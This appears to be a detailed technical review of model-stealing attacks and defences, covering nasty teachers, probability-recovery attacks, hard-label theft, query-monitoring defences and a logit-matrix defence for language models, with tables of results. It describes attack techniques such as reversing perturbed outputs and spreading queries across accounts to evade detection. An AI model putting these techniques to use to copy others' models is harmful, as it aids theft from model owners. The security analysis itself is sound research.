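| ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30 | 63.45 | 23.78 | 60.46 | 62.09 |

On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 reached 71.01% and 71.06% with the two methods, against 3.15% with ordinary distillation from the nasty teacher. Both scores are a little over two points above training on labels alone, somewhat more than half the gain an ordinary teacher would have given. Both methods beat labels alone in all 13 tests, five of which used ResNet-50 teachers. The margin was 0.11 to 2.86 points for high-temperature composition and 0.90 to 5.32 points for the sequence. By contrast, when Jandial and colleagues ran the skeptical student on Tiny-ImageNet, it scored four to eight points below labels alone.

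The search for settings probably makes both methods look somewhat better than they are. A full search over the listed values of $m$, $\alpha$ and the temperature covers 144 combinations, or 180 on Tiny-ImageNet, and the best of that many attempts has an advantage over a single standard recipe. This matters most for high-temperature composition on Tiny-ImageNet, where no gain over training on labels alone exceeded 0.6 points.

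The column for ordinary distillation also helps explain why MobileNetV2 sometimes fails almost completely. On CIFAR-10, Jandial and colleagues distilled into it at temperature 20 and got 31.73%, while Kundu and colleagues used temperature 4 and got 88.13%. Both used a nasty ResNet-18 trained with the same weight, 0.04, on the misleading term. The number of classes was also the same, so the higher temperature is a likely cause, though other details of training differed.

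### Where do the extra points come from?

The gain from the sequence of contrastive models may come from the networks the attacker adds, which all learn from the true labels and usually have the same architecture as the teacher. With the same pictures, labels and computing power, he could train an ordinary ResNet-18 and distil from that, without querying the owner's model. The "ordinary teacher" column shows roughly what he would get, and in seven of the 13 tests it was higher than the sequence's result. Jandial and colleagues didn't test an average without the nasty teacher, so they didn't show how much the nasty teacher contributed.

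A version of the attack that needs less compute adds only one small ShuffleNetV2 to the nasty ResNet-18. A ShuffleNetV2 student then reached 72.71% on CIFAR-100, still 1.28 points higher than one trained on labels alone. But networks often improve when they learn from another network of the same design, so the objection applies here too.

Ye and colleagues later supplied the missing comparison between high-temperature composition and a student trained by label smoothing, and also tested two newer attacks. *Averager Student* (Keser and Toreyin, 2023) proposed replacing the teacher's separate answers with an average over pictures with the same label. *Markov Knowledge Distillation* (Yang and Ye, 2024) added a trainable transformation to the distillation process. The next table gives the accuracies of students of nasty teachers, in percent.

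| Teacher and student | Label smoothing, no teacher | High-temperature composition | Averager student | Markov distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| VGG16, VGG11 | 71.94 | 70.77 | 71.58 | 73.44 |
| VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 70.75 | 72.83 | 72.70 |
| ResNet-50, VGG11 | 71.94 | 70.16 | 71.94 | 72.03 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 77.94 | 78.33 | 78.92 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | | |
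| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 63.50 | 64.43 | 64.49 |
| ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61 | 60.98 | 60.31 | 61.55 |

High-temperature composition fell below label smoothing in five of the six pairs. However, Ye and colleagues ran it only at temperature 20 with a weight of 0.01 on the teacher's part, so the student learned almost entirely from hard labels, which weakens the evidence against the method. Jandial and colleagues searched for the best setting, so their students could well have done better, but no one has shown that they would have beaten label smoothing.

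Markov distillation beat label smoothing in all six pairs. Three of the margins are at most 0.16 points and could be due to chance, but the other three are between 0.93 and 1.50 points. Markov distillation never beat label smoothing with CMI-minimised teachers, so its better results with nasty teachers probably depend on something in those teachers' outputs.

This is the best evidence that a student with all the true labels can learn from a nasty teacher. But Yang and Ye describe nasty teachers as resistant, by the label-smoothing test, to the leading earlier distillation methods. The gain is also small, at most 1.5 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet the nasty teachers were weaker than the original ones.

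### Attackers without labels or pictures

An attacker without labels doesn't know which class to favour, so label smoothing can't explain his success. Jandial and colleagues repeated high-temperature composition on the same pictures without their labels. On CIFAR-10, a plain CNN reached 87.48%, compared with 82.64% by ordinary distillation from the nasty teacher. On CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 reached 74.17%, compared with 64.41%. In the main experiments, it reached 71.43% with true labels and 74.43% with an ordinary teacher, so its score without labels beat the first and almost equalled the second.

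Everything these students learned about the classes came from the teacher, but the test can't show that they learned from the probabilities of wrong answers. The pictures were the teacher's own training images, so its top answers were probably nearly all correct. An attacker could therefore use the top answer for each picture as its label and apply label smoothing. Jandial and colleagues don't compare their students with one trained this way, so the extra 2.74 points over training on true labels could again come from smoothing.

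Flattening the teacher's output probabilities also helps an attacker who has only some of the training images. With 10% of the training data, students that learned from the nasty teacher through high-temperature composition scored about 15 points higher than those that learned through ordinary distillation.

Both groups also tested attackers who had no images. Jandial and colleagues added high-temperature composition to DAFL, the method that generates its own training images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the plain CNN from 16.38% to 26.03%, MobileNetV2 from 41.79% to 52.96%, and ShuffleNetV2 from 70.04% to 76.29%. The plain CNN would still be of little use, but all three students did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

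Kundu and colleagues trained the skeptical student with a similar technique, zero-shot knowledge transfer. There are no labels to train the later layers, so the extra classifier learns from the teacher and then teaches the final classifier. The next table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. In the first two rows, the student also has access to some of the teacher's internal features, which a public service would not normally reveal.

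| | Ordinary student | Skeptical student |
|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher, with internal features | 80.34 | 86.14 |
| Ordinary teacher, with internal features | 90.54 | 91.93 |
| Nasty teacher, outputs only | 20.95 | 79.93 |
| Ordinary teacher, outputs only | 22.08 | 80.71 |

The ordinary student also failed with an ordinary teacher, so the nasty training wasn't what held it back. The rise from 20.95% to 79.93% is therefore weak evidence that Kundu and colleagues' method defeats the nasty teacher, although they present it as such. Comparing the two skeptical students is more informative. When the attacker had only the teacher's outputs, replacing the ordinary teacher with a nasty one lowered the skeptical student's accuracy by less than one percentage point, to about 80%. In that test, the defence gave almost no protection against an attacker who starts with nothing.

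### A stronger nasty teacher

Jandial and colleagues also turned their second attack into a defence. The owner can train such a sequence of networks and release one of the later ones instead of an average. Each new network learns to differ from the one before it and tends to have more peaks than the original nasty teacher. These extra false peaks should confuse students more.

A teacher's lower accuracy might by itself harm students. To check this, Jandial and colleagues also stopped training an ordinary nasty teacher early, when its accuracy had fallen to about that of the new teacher. The table shows accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 teachers on CIFAR-100.

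| | CIFAR-10: nasty | CIFAR-10: nasty, stopped early | CIFAR-10: strengthened | CIFAR-100: nasty | CIFAR-100: nasty, stopped early | CIFAR-100: strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 94.28 | 93.02 | 92.99 | 77.40 | 76.20 | 75.44 |
| Plain CNN student | 82.27 | 84.62 | 80.13 | 58.93 | 58.45 | 54.26 |
| MobileNetV2 student | 31.73 | 28.58 | 22.12 | 3.03 | 2.16 | 1.40 |
| ShuffleNetV2 student | 79.73 | 87.81 | 73.23 | 63.16 | 62.95 | 54.00 |

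The strengthened teacher harmed every student more than either alternative did, so its lower accuracy doesn't explain the result. The improvement is clearest for the plain CNN on CIFAR-100, which fell below its labels-only accuracy of 58.38% with the strengthened teacher but not with the original nasty teacher. Jandial and colleagues say the strengthened teacher loses less than 2% accuracy, which is true compared with the nasty teacher. Compared with an ordinary teacher, it loses 2.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.52 on CIFAR-100.

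All the students in this comparison learned by ordinary distillation. Jandial and colleagues didn't report how well the strengthened teacher holds up against either of their own attacks or the skeptical student, although an attacker could use any of the three.

High-temperature composition would probably still work. Suppose the strengthened teacher gives the cat photograph three false peaks, so the logits are 6 for cat, 4.5 for dog, 5.5 for truck and 5 for ship. At temperature 50, mixed with the true label as before, the target becomes 0.33 for cat, 0.22 for dog, 0.23 for truck and 0.22 for ship. This target is closer to label smoothing than the original nasty teacher's, because raising all the wrong classes leaves smaller differences among them. The extra peaks hide more of the teacher's knowledge, but an attacker who flattens the answers would avoid the harm just as easily.

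## Can an attacker clean the answers, or use only the top one?

An attacker who flattens a nasty teacher's probabilities limits the harm but doesn't learn what probabilities an ordinary teacher would have given. With defences such as reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning, the teacher computes correct probabilities before the server distorts them, so the attacker can try to recover the originals. The attacker can also ignore the probabilities and train only on the top answer, which some defences never change.

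### Working back to the true probabilities

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part attack. The first part identifies the defence from statistical differences between altered and unaltered answers. The second is a generative network that estimates the original probabilities from each altered answer. The attacker then trains the student model on these estimates.

To train the recovery network, the attacker needs pairs of probability lists from before and after the defence, but the service returns only the lists from after. He therefore trains several small classifiers, known as shadow models, on public pictures and applies the defence he suspects to their probabilities. The network learns from these pairs to reverse the change, and he then runs it on the teacher's answers. How well this works depends on how closely the shadow models' probabilities resemble the teacher's.

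*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes the same two-part design and reports that it improved students' accuracy by up to 82.42% across five datasets and four defences. It also reports promising results against unknown defences in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran the recovery part themselves in *ModelGuard* and found much smaller gains. They told the attacker which defence he faced, so he didn't need the detector, and gave him 20 shadow models and a million pairs. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object classes, recovery raised the student's accuracy against prediction poisoning from 66.20% to 80.16%, close to the 83.00% it reached without a defence. On the birds of CUB-200, accuracy rose from 49.90% to 60.94%, which regained about half of the accuracy lost to the defence. Against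 adaptive misinformation on the same birds, recovery cut the student's accuracy from 52.09% to 39.09%. The shadow models probably contributed to this drop, because the same network reached 53.43% there when Tang and colleagues trained it on better pairs.

### The best possible guess

Tang and colleagues then asked how well any attacker could do. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the true lists that could have produced the one the attacker received, weighted by how likely each was. For instance, reverse sigmoid turns both 0.002 and 0.21 into 0.275 before rescaling. If the true value is 0.002 nine times out of ten, the best estimate is 0.023, which is never exactly right but is usually much closer to the true value than 0.275 is.

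Tang and colleagues' attack approximates this average with a table. The attacker generates a million plausible true lists, applies the defence to each, and finds those whose altered versions nearly match the list he received. He then averages the true versions of these matches and uses the result as his soft target. They call this the Partial Bayes Attack because no one could compute a complete table.

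They tested several attacks on each defence. The attacker had 50,000 unlabelled photographs from general collections and a student model with the teacher's architecture, pretrained on ImageNet. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the accuracy of a passive attacker's student, in percent, and the second is the best result of any attack they tried.

| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
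|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00 → 83.00 | 71.28 → 71.28 | 65.96 → 65.96 | 87.32 → 87.86 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92 → 82.81 | 57.71 → 71.35 | 62.80 → 65.44 | 84.86 → 86.58 |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.20 → 82.80 | 49.90 → 71.16 | 59.37 → 65.25 | 83.61 → 87.20 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.22 → 82.78 | 52.09 → 71.61 | 63.45 → 65.59 | 82.84 → 87.13 |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02 → 80.83 | 32.14 → 67.69 | 53.09 → 62.54 | 75.06 → 85.63 |
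| ModelGuard-S | 71.72 → 75.17 | 52.97 → 55.56 | 57.52 → 59.74 | 84.11 → 85.36 |
| Top label only | 72.47 → 75.81 | 49.10 → 53.33 | 55.54 → 61.19 | 83.51 → 86.16 |

The three older defences gave almost no protection against the best attack. Prediction poisoning lowered the passive attacker's score on the bird dataset by 21 points, but the adaptive attacker recovered all but 0.12 of those points.

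These results are close to a worst case for the defender. Tang and colleagues generated the table's lists by varying the teacher's true answers, which a real attacker doesn't have, although they didn't tell the attacker which list belonged to which picture. The attacker must also be able to reproduce the perturbation. That seems to require the defender's proxy student for prediction poisoning, and the second network that supplies the false answers for adaptive misinformation. An owner could keep both secret. The results with shadow models are probably a better guide to what an ordinary attacker would recover.

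### Making many answers look the same

Tang and colleagues' own defence, ModelGuard, has two versions. ModelGuard-W is designed for an attacker who trains on the answers more or less as received. It returns the most damaging list of probabilities within a limit on the total change. It hurt passive attackers more than any other defence in the table, but the Partial Bayes Attack undid most of the damage.

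ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible guesser. Let $Y$ be the teacher's true lists for *N* queries with *K* classes each, $\hat Y$ the lists the service returns, and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's estimate of $Y$. Whatever method he uses,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y-Y\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{NK}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NK}\,h(Y\mid \hat Y)\right)$$

where $h(Y\mid\hat Y)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the true lists that remains after he has seen the returned ones. This equals $h(Y)-I(Y;\hat Y)$, and the defence can't change $h(Y)$. It therefore minimises $I(Y;\hat Y)$, the mutual information between true and returned lists, under two limits that protect the customer. The top class must stay the same, and the total change to any single answer must not exceed $\varepsilon$, which was 1.0 in the main tests.

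The service replaces many lists with one. For each class, it keeps a sequence of stored lists. When a new answer has "cat" on top, the service returns the first stored cat list within the limit. If there is none, it adds the new list to the end of the sequence and returns it unaltered.

Suppose the first cat picture got 0.70 for cat and 0.10 for each of the other three classes. The answer for the usual cat photograph, 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog, differs from that list by about 0.4 in total. The service therefore returns the stored list, and dog no longer ranks above truck. The attacker can't reverse this, because every picture in the group gets the same answer. Two lists that both give cat at least 0.5 can't differ by more than 1.0, so with the limit set at 1.0, one stored list can replace all the confident answers for a class, leaving the attacker with little more than a hard label.

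The service returns the first stored list within the limit rather than the closest, because the closest can change as the collection grows. When Tang and colleagues sent 50,000 Caltech256 queries twice to a version that used the closest list, 2,335 answers changed. Averaging the two answers to each of those queries cut the mean distance to the true list from 0.300 to 0.193.

Simple rounding also merges answers, but it leaves too many distinct lists of probabilities. When the service rounded each one to one decimal place, the best attack on Caltech256 still reached 81.76%.

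ModelGuard-S doesn't lower the teacher's accuracy, and it adds little to the response time. It does make the confidence scores less reliable for customers, since a limit of 1.0 lets a single probability be off by 0.5. Tang and colleagues measured how well confidence separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separation was at least 0.8 for limits up to 0.75, and in most cases at least 0.7 for limits up to 1.5. A service that returns only the top label always scores 0.5 on this scale.

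The inequality guarantees an error in the recovered probabilities, but a student trained on them may still perform well. A service that returns only labels hides the probabilities far more thoroughly than ModelGuard-S does, and students still learned a lot from the labels.

### The hard-label floor

If a defence never changes the top class, an attacker can keep only that class from each answer and train any student he could have trained on the undefended service's hard labels. This holds even if he chooses queries based on earlier answers, because he can base those choices on the top classes alone. Such a defence therefore can't make the best attack less effective than the best one that uses only hard labels, however it changes the other probabilities.

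The experiments match the argument. On Caltech256, a student trained only on the top classes reached the same 72.47% accuracy against reverse sigmoid, prediction poisoning and both versions of ModelGuard. ModelGuard-W held passive attackers to 56.02%, but they could gain about 16 points just by discarding the probabilities.

Such a defence can remove only the difference between training on full probabilities and training on hard labels. In these tests the difference was 10.5 points on Caltech256, 22.2 on CUB-200, 10.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on CIFAR-10.

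Even that overstates what it can remove, because an attacker can get more information from hard labels by sending extra queries. In one attack Tang and colleagues tried, the attacker sends three randomly cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averages the answers. If two come back as "cat" and one as "dog", the soft target is 0.67 for "cat" and 0.33 for "dog". Against the service that returned only top labels, this raised the student's accuracy from 72.47% to 75.81% on Caltech256 and from 55.54% to 61.19% on CIFAR-100.

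The same trick must work on ModelGuard-S if the attacker first reduces each answer to its top class. Tang and colleagues ran the averaging attack on ModelGuard-S only with the full returned lists, so the best attack results they report against it on Caltech256, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are slightly too low. The true figures are at least 75.81%, 61.19% and 86.16%, the same as for a service that returns no probabilities. ModelGuard-S therefore protects a model about as well as withholding the probabilities does and is somewhat more useful to customers, which is still a good result for a perturbation defence.

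### How much can a thief learn from labels alone?

The floor is high when there are few classes and the attacker has many suitable pictures. With 50,000 queries, he gets about 5,000 labels per class on CIFAR-10 but only 250 on CUB-200. Caltech256 has more classes than CUB-200, yet its students lost less without the probabilities, probably because general photographs look more like its everyday objects than like 200 species of bird.

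*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, notes that labels alone are sometimes enough to make an almost identical copy. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) measures how the student's accuracy depends on the number of queries. The teacher was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.61% accuracy that returned only its top label. The next table gives student accuracies in percent. The ResNet-18 students were pretrained on ImageNet, while SimpleNet, a smaller network, started from scratch.

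| Queries | ResNet-18, teacher's own data | ResNet-18, similar photographs | ResNet-18, generated pictures | SimpleNet, teacher's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31 | 71.32 | 66.06 | 50.41 |
| 5,000 | 89.11 | 82.19 | 69.44 | 72.28 |
| 10,000 | 92.01 | 84.83 | 73.72 | 79.55 |
| 20,000 | 93.35 | 87.32 | 76.31 | 85.15 |
| 45,000 | 95.29 | 89.43 | 77.10 | 90.45 |

With 45,000 pictures from the teacher's own dataset, the student beat the teacher, presumably because it had already been trained on ImageNet. The third column describes an attacker who had no pictures of his own and made them with a public image generator. When he used active learning, which picks the most informative examples, to choose which pictures to send, his result at 10,000 queries rose from 73.72% to 78.51%.

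At 1,000 queries, the ResNet-18 student scored 32 points higher than SimpleNet on the same kind of data. The two differ in design as well as in earlier training, but the gap suggests that an attacker who starts from a good public network needs far fewer labels. Such networks are easy to get, so the floor is likely to be higher in practice than in experiments where the student starts untrained.

A student trained on hard labels, meaning only the top answers, does much worse when the attacker has poor pictures. Tang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only 1,000 photographs and altered them to make the rest of his queries. On CUB-200, the student reached 28.48% accuracy with full probabilities and 11.48% with hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an earlier CIFAR-10 result by Atli and colleagues, in which a student trained on 100,000 unrelated pictures reached 88.2% with probabilities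 but only 53.6% with labels. They reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every one that compared the two found that probabilities make a better student. Withholding or scrambling the probabilities therefore helps the owner, especially against an attacker with few or unsuitable pictures.

*Attackers Can Do Better* also tested whether existing defences could stop theft by labels. It covered three:

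- a method by Grana that perturbs the input before the teacher classifies it,
- a region-based classifier by Cao and Gong, used to perturb the output label,
- training the teacher from scratch, so that it doesn't share public pretrained weights with the student.

Oliynyk and colleagues allowed the first two defences to change about 1% of the teacher's labels. In most cases the student's accuracy fell by no more than one point, which isn't surprising with 99% of the labels unchanged. Training the student from scratch didn't make the defences more effective. They conclude that no current proactive defence protects an image classifier against an attacker who uses only labels.

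The conclusion extends to defences that alter scores, such as reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning, but the experiments couldn't test these because their teachers returned no probabilities. Defences that preserve the top answer need no experiment, because the floor argument already covers them. Only defences that change the top answer for more than 1% of the attacker's queries could in principle do better.

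### Giving up the fixed answer

Adaptive misinformation is a defence of that kind, because it gives false top answers to unfamiliar pictures. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the accuracy of a student trained on hard labels from 49.10% to 27.27% on CUB-200, well below the floor. The student's accuracy fell by 2.7 to 5.3 points on the other three datasets. Honest users lost 0.8 to 1.5 points of accuracy. But the service also returned probabilities, and the best attack used them to reach 71.61% accuracy on CUB-200. An owner worried about a very well-informed attacker would do better to give the false answers as labels only.

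Kariyappa and other colleagues later proposed an ensemble of diverse models. *Isolation and Induction* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a set of networks that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, making the service's output on those inputs unpredictable. The networks should agree on ordinary pictures, so it matters little which one produces the output. They contradict one another on an attacker's unrelated pictures, so the attacker's student model has to learn from labels that follow no single rule.

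The owner has to train and store several networks, and a customer with an unusual picture gets one of several conflicting answers. Tang and colleagues point out that an attacker can average out any random perturbation by repeating the query, so the owner should always send the same picture to the same network rather than choose a network at random for each query.

Guo and colleagues instead train a single teacher to give uninformative answers to unfamiliar pictures, which avoids extra work at each query. They report that this cut students' accuracy by up to 48%. All these methods rely on the attacker's pictures differing from the customers'. Guo and colleagues concede that theft is "generally inevitable" if the two are similar enough and the attacker can send enough queries, because the service has to answer its customers correctly. The similar photographs in the table above come close to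 that case.

QUEEN, a defence from 2025, looks for suspicious runs of queries instead of judging each picture alone. It scores queries by where they fall among the teacher's internal features and keeps a running total. Once the total passes a threshold that suggests an attempt to copy the model, the service alters its probabilities so that the student's training steps point the wrong way. Occasional customers get clean answers, and so does an attacker until he crosses the threshold. A heavy but honest user may cross it too and get altered answers.

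The service also has to remember what each user has sent. Kariyappa and Qureshi object that defences of this type scale badly and fail when several users collude. An attacker could collect the 45,000 labels in the table from 45 accounts with 1,000 queries each, and no account would have to look unusual if its pictures resembled those of ordinary customers. Real campaigns may already be spread more thinly, since those that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

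## Can a language model release token probabilities without teaching a rival?

A language model writes by repeated classification. It reads the text so far and computes a logit and a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as an image classifier does for its classes. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the largest image collection in the experiments above.

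Suppose a teacher model gives the next word after "She stirred her" a probability of 0.5 for "coffee", 0.3 for "tea" and 0.1 for "soup". An attacker who trains on text sees only the word the teacher picked, perhaps "tea", and uses it as a hard label. With the probabilities, the attacker would also learn from the same position that coffee and soup fit and that "gravel" doesn't. Text alone would be enough to estimate the probabilities if it contained many samples of the next word after the same passage, but most long passages occur only once, so the attacker gets a single draw from each distribution.

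The usual recipe for distilling from probabilities starts with a question and a reference answer of $l$ tokens. As Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, set it out, the student minimises

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\frac1l\sum_{t=1}^{l}-\log q_t(o_t)\;+\;\alpha\,\frac1l\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

where $o_t$ is token *t* of the reference answer, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the teacher's and student's distributions after the question and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer. This is the image student's loss with one pair of terms per token. The teacher writes nothing here. It only gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in an existing text. For a language model, the labels-only baseline is ordinary training on the reference answers.

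The KL term compares the teacher's and student's lists of probabilities entry by entry, so the two models normally need the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model treats "distillation" as a single token and the other splits it in two, the first model's probability for the whole word has no counterpart in the second model's list. This problem doesn't arise when the student trains on the teacher's text, because the student can split the text with its own tokeniser. Fang and colleagues therefore paired teachers and students only within a model family.

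### What commercial services still return

Services that release token probabilities usually return their logarithms (logprobs) for the few most likely tokens. Many of the newest commercial models no longer return them. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove logprobs from any request where the model reasons before answering. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so their users get no token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and apparently still return logprobs when it is off.

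Google promoted logprobs (the log probabilities of tokens) in a 2025 developer guide, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, then dropped them from newer models. J_Kvt reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. Someone replied that the change was intended for all Gemini 3 models. According to Anthropic's page *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, the company ignores requests for logprobs in the interface it offers to software written for OpenAI's models.

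Libon and colleagues attribute such restrictions to the risk of extraction and cite a 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered part of a commercial model's weights through its API. That attack calculates weights directly instead of training a student model, but withholding the probabilities hinders both methods.

Services that return logprobs return very few of them. Google's interface accepts requests for between 1 and 20 tokens at each step, according to the reference pages of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. In the experiments that follow, the attacker gets a score for every token in the vocabulary, at every position of a text the attacker supplies. The results therefore matter most to services that want to offer much more than these companies now do.

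### A matrix that misleads the student

Fang and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and multiply its logits $z$ by a fixed matrix before the softmax:

$$z'=(E+AB)\,z$$

$E$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. $B$ reduces the 150,000 logits to 32 weighted sums, and $A$ turns those sums into corrections to the original logits across the whole vocabulary. A full matrix would contain over 22 billion numbers, about three times as many as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, has. $A$ and $B$ together contain about 10 million, so they add little work for each answer.

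The owner trains $A$ and $B$ to minimise

$$L_M=-\frac1l\sum_{t=1}^{l}\log p'_t(o_t)+\lambda\,\frac{\langle g,g'\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}$$

where $p'_t$ is the altered distribution, $g$ is the gradient a proxy student would get from the original logits, and $g'$ is the gradient it gets from the altered ones. The first term keeps the correct token likely. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so lowering it turns the student's training step away from its proper direction. Prediction poisoning does the same for image classifiers, but it computes a new distortion for every answer. Here the owner needs the proxy only during training, and one matrix has to work for every query.

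$B$ starts at zero, so the matrix starts as the identity and the cosine starts at 1. In the run on Llama-3.1-8B that Fang and colleagues plotted, the cosine hardly changed for 300 steps while the first term improved. It then fell quickly and settled near −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. This is a large change, because half of the student's loss comes from the reference answers, which the matrix can't change. But they measured the cosine on the proxy, and only for the gradients of its second-to-last layer.

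Both terms are necessary. Without the first, the teacher's accuracy collapsed. A larger $\lambda$ or more than 32 sums generally hurt students' performance more but also reduced the teacher's accuracy.

### Does it take away the attacker's gain?

The next table gives students' accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. In each pair, the first figure is for an unprotected teacher and the second is for the same teacher with the matrix. Ordinary distillation uses the KL term above. MiniLLM reverses it to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which mainly penalises a student for giving high probability to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. AlphaNet and ABKD use adjustable mixtures of the two penalties.

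| Student | Reference answers only | Ordinary distillation | AlphaNet | MiniLLM | ABKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39 | 73.09 → 71.65 | 74.07 → 70.20 | 73.92 → 71.49 | 73.84 → 71.11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83 | 62.85 → 58.53 | 62.93 → 50.95 | 63.76 → 54.44 | 62.47 → 54.28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.54 | 38.06 → 35.94 | 40.79 → 37.23 | 41.24 → 37.68 | 40.11 → 37.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.85 | 46.25 → 42.91 | 46.25 → 41.47 | 48.14 → 41.09 | 45.34 → 40.03 |
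| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.40 | 23.96 → 20.09 | 25.78 → 23.58 | 25.63 → 22.29 | 23.88 → 19.94 |

The matrix lowered every student's accuracy, by 4.5 points on average. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-1.5B under AlphaNet, from 62.93% to 50.95%, well below the 58.83% it reached when trained on reference answers alone. The defense was much less effective against the largest Qwen student, which lost only 1.44 points under ordinary distillation and stayed 3.26 points above its baseline, so the attacker kept more than two thirds of the gain from distillation.

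The Llama results are weak evidence for the defence because distilling from the unprotected Llama teacher helped in only three of the eight cases, and by at most 1.29 points, which left the defence little gain to remove. Across both families, distillation from the unprotected teacher beat the baseline in 15 cases. With the matrix in place, the student still beat the baseline in seven of those.

The defence did best on MATH, a set of harder problems, where Fang and colleagues tested only Qwen models. All 12 combinations of student and distillation method scored below the baseline of training on reference answers alone. Under ordinary distillation, for example, the defence lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 50.8% to 44.0%, against a baseline of 49.4%. However, it also lowered the teacher's score from 53.8% to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues call this decrease marginal, but 3.4 points is a similar size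 to the attacker's gain from the unprotected teacher, which was only 1.4 to 5.0 points. The test also has only 500 problems, so chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by about two points.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, students lost between 1.3 and 4.0 points, and 16 of the 20 finished below the baseline. Fang and colleagues think the effect is smaller than on GSM8K because errors build up over long mathematical solutions, while many MMLU questions only require picking an option. The MMLU baseline is also unusual because its Qwen students had already learned from their teacher's text. MMLU has no worked solutions, so Fang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model write them and kept 15,000 correct ones.

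The harm the matrix does depends heavily on the proxy. For the Qwen family, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained further to follow instructions. When the attacker's student was that same model, it lost an average of 10.8 points on GSM8K over the four methods. Qwen2.5-3B, which has the same architecture but different weights, lost 2.6. The gap was smaller for Llama, where the proxy lost 6.7 points and its counterpart without instruction training lost 5.1. Still, the Qwen result suggests that much of the distortion can be specific to one set of weights, and a real owner wouldn't know the weights of the attacker's student.

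The owner may also need to know what kind of task a rival will use for distillation. Fang and colleagues appear to have trained a separate matrix for each benchmark, and they don't report testing whether a matrix trained on one benchmark protects against distillation on another.

### What does the theorem prove?

Fang and colleagues support the matrix with a theorem about conditional mutual information, the measure of how much an output reveals beyond the correct label. If $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ the correct next token, $Z$ the original logits and $Z'$ the altered ones, then

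$$I(X;Z\mid Y)\ \ge\ I(X;Z'\mid Y)$$

They conclude that such matrices are "universally beneficial" for reducing this information. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Their proof splits the information in the original logits into two parts:

$$I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z'\mid Y)+I(X;Z\mid Z',Y)$$

The last term is the additional information the original logits give someone who already has the altered ones. It can't be negative, which proves the inequality. But if the matrix is invertible, the altered logits determine the original ones exactly, so the last term is zero and the two sides are equal. The theorem also holds for the identity matrix, which leaves the logits unchanged and so provides no protection.

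The photograph of the cat shows the difference between hiding information and misplacing it. Its logits were 6 for cat, 4 for dog, and 0 for truck and ship. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

swaps dog and truck, so the service reports 6, 0, 4 and 0. A student trained on many such lists would learn that cats look like trucks. Nothing has gone missing, though, and anyone who knows about the swap can reverse it. (This matrix would be useless in practice, because it would also label every dog a truck. The first term of the training loss discourages such mistakes.) The swap is the identity plus a correction built from a single weighted sum, a small version of the matrix with 32.

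Almost every matrix of this form is invertible. $E+AB$ has an inverse whenever the much smaller matrix $E_{32}+BA$ does, where $E_{32}$ is the identity with 32 rows, and the inverse is then

$$(E+AB)^{-1}=E-A\,(E_{32}+BA)^{-1}B$$

This would fail only if training produced a very special combination of $A$ and $B$. No term in the loss favors such a combination, and Fang and colleagues don't discuss whether their matrices are invertible.

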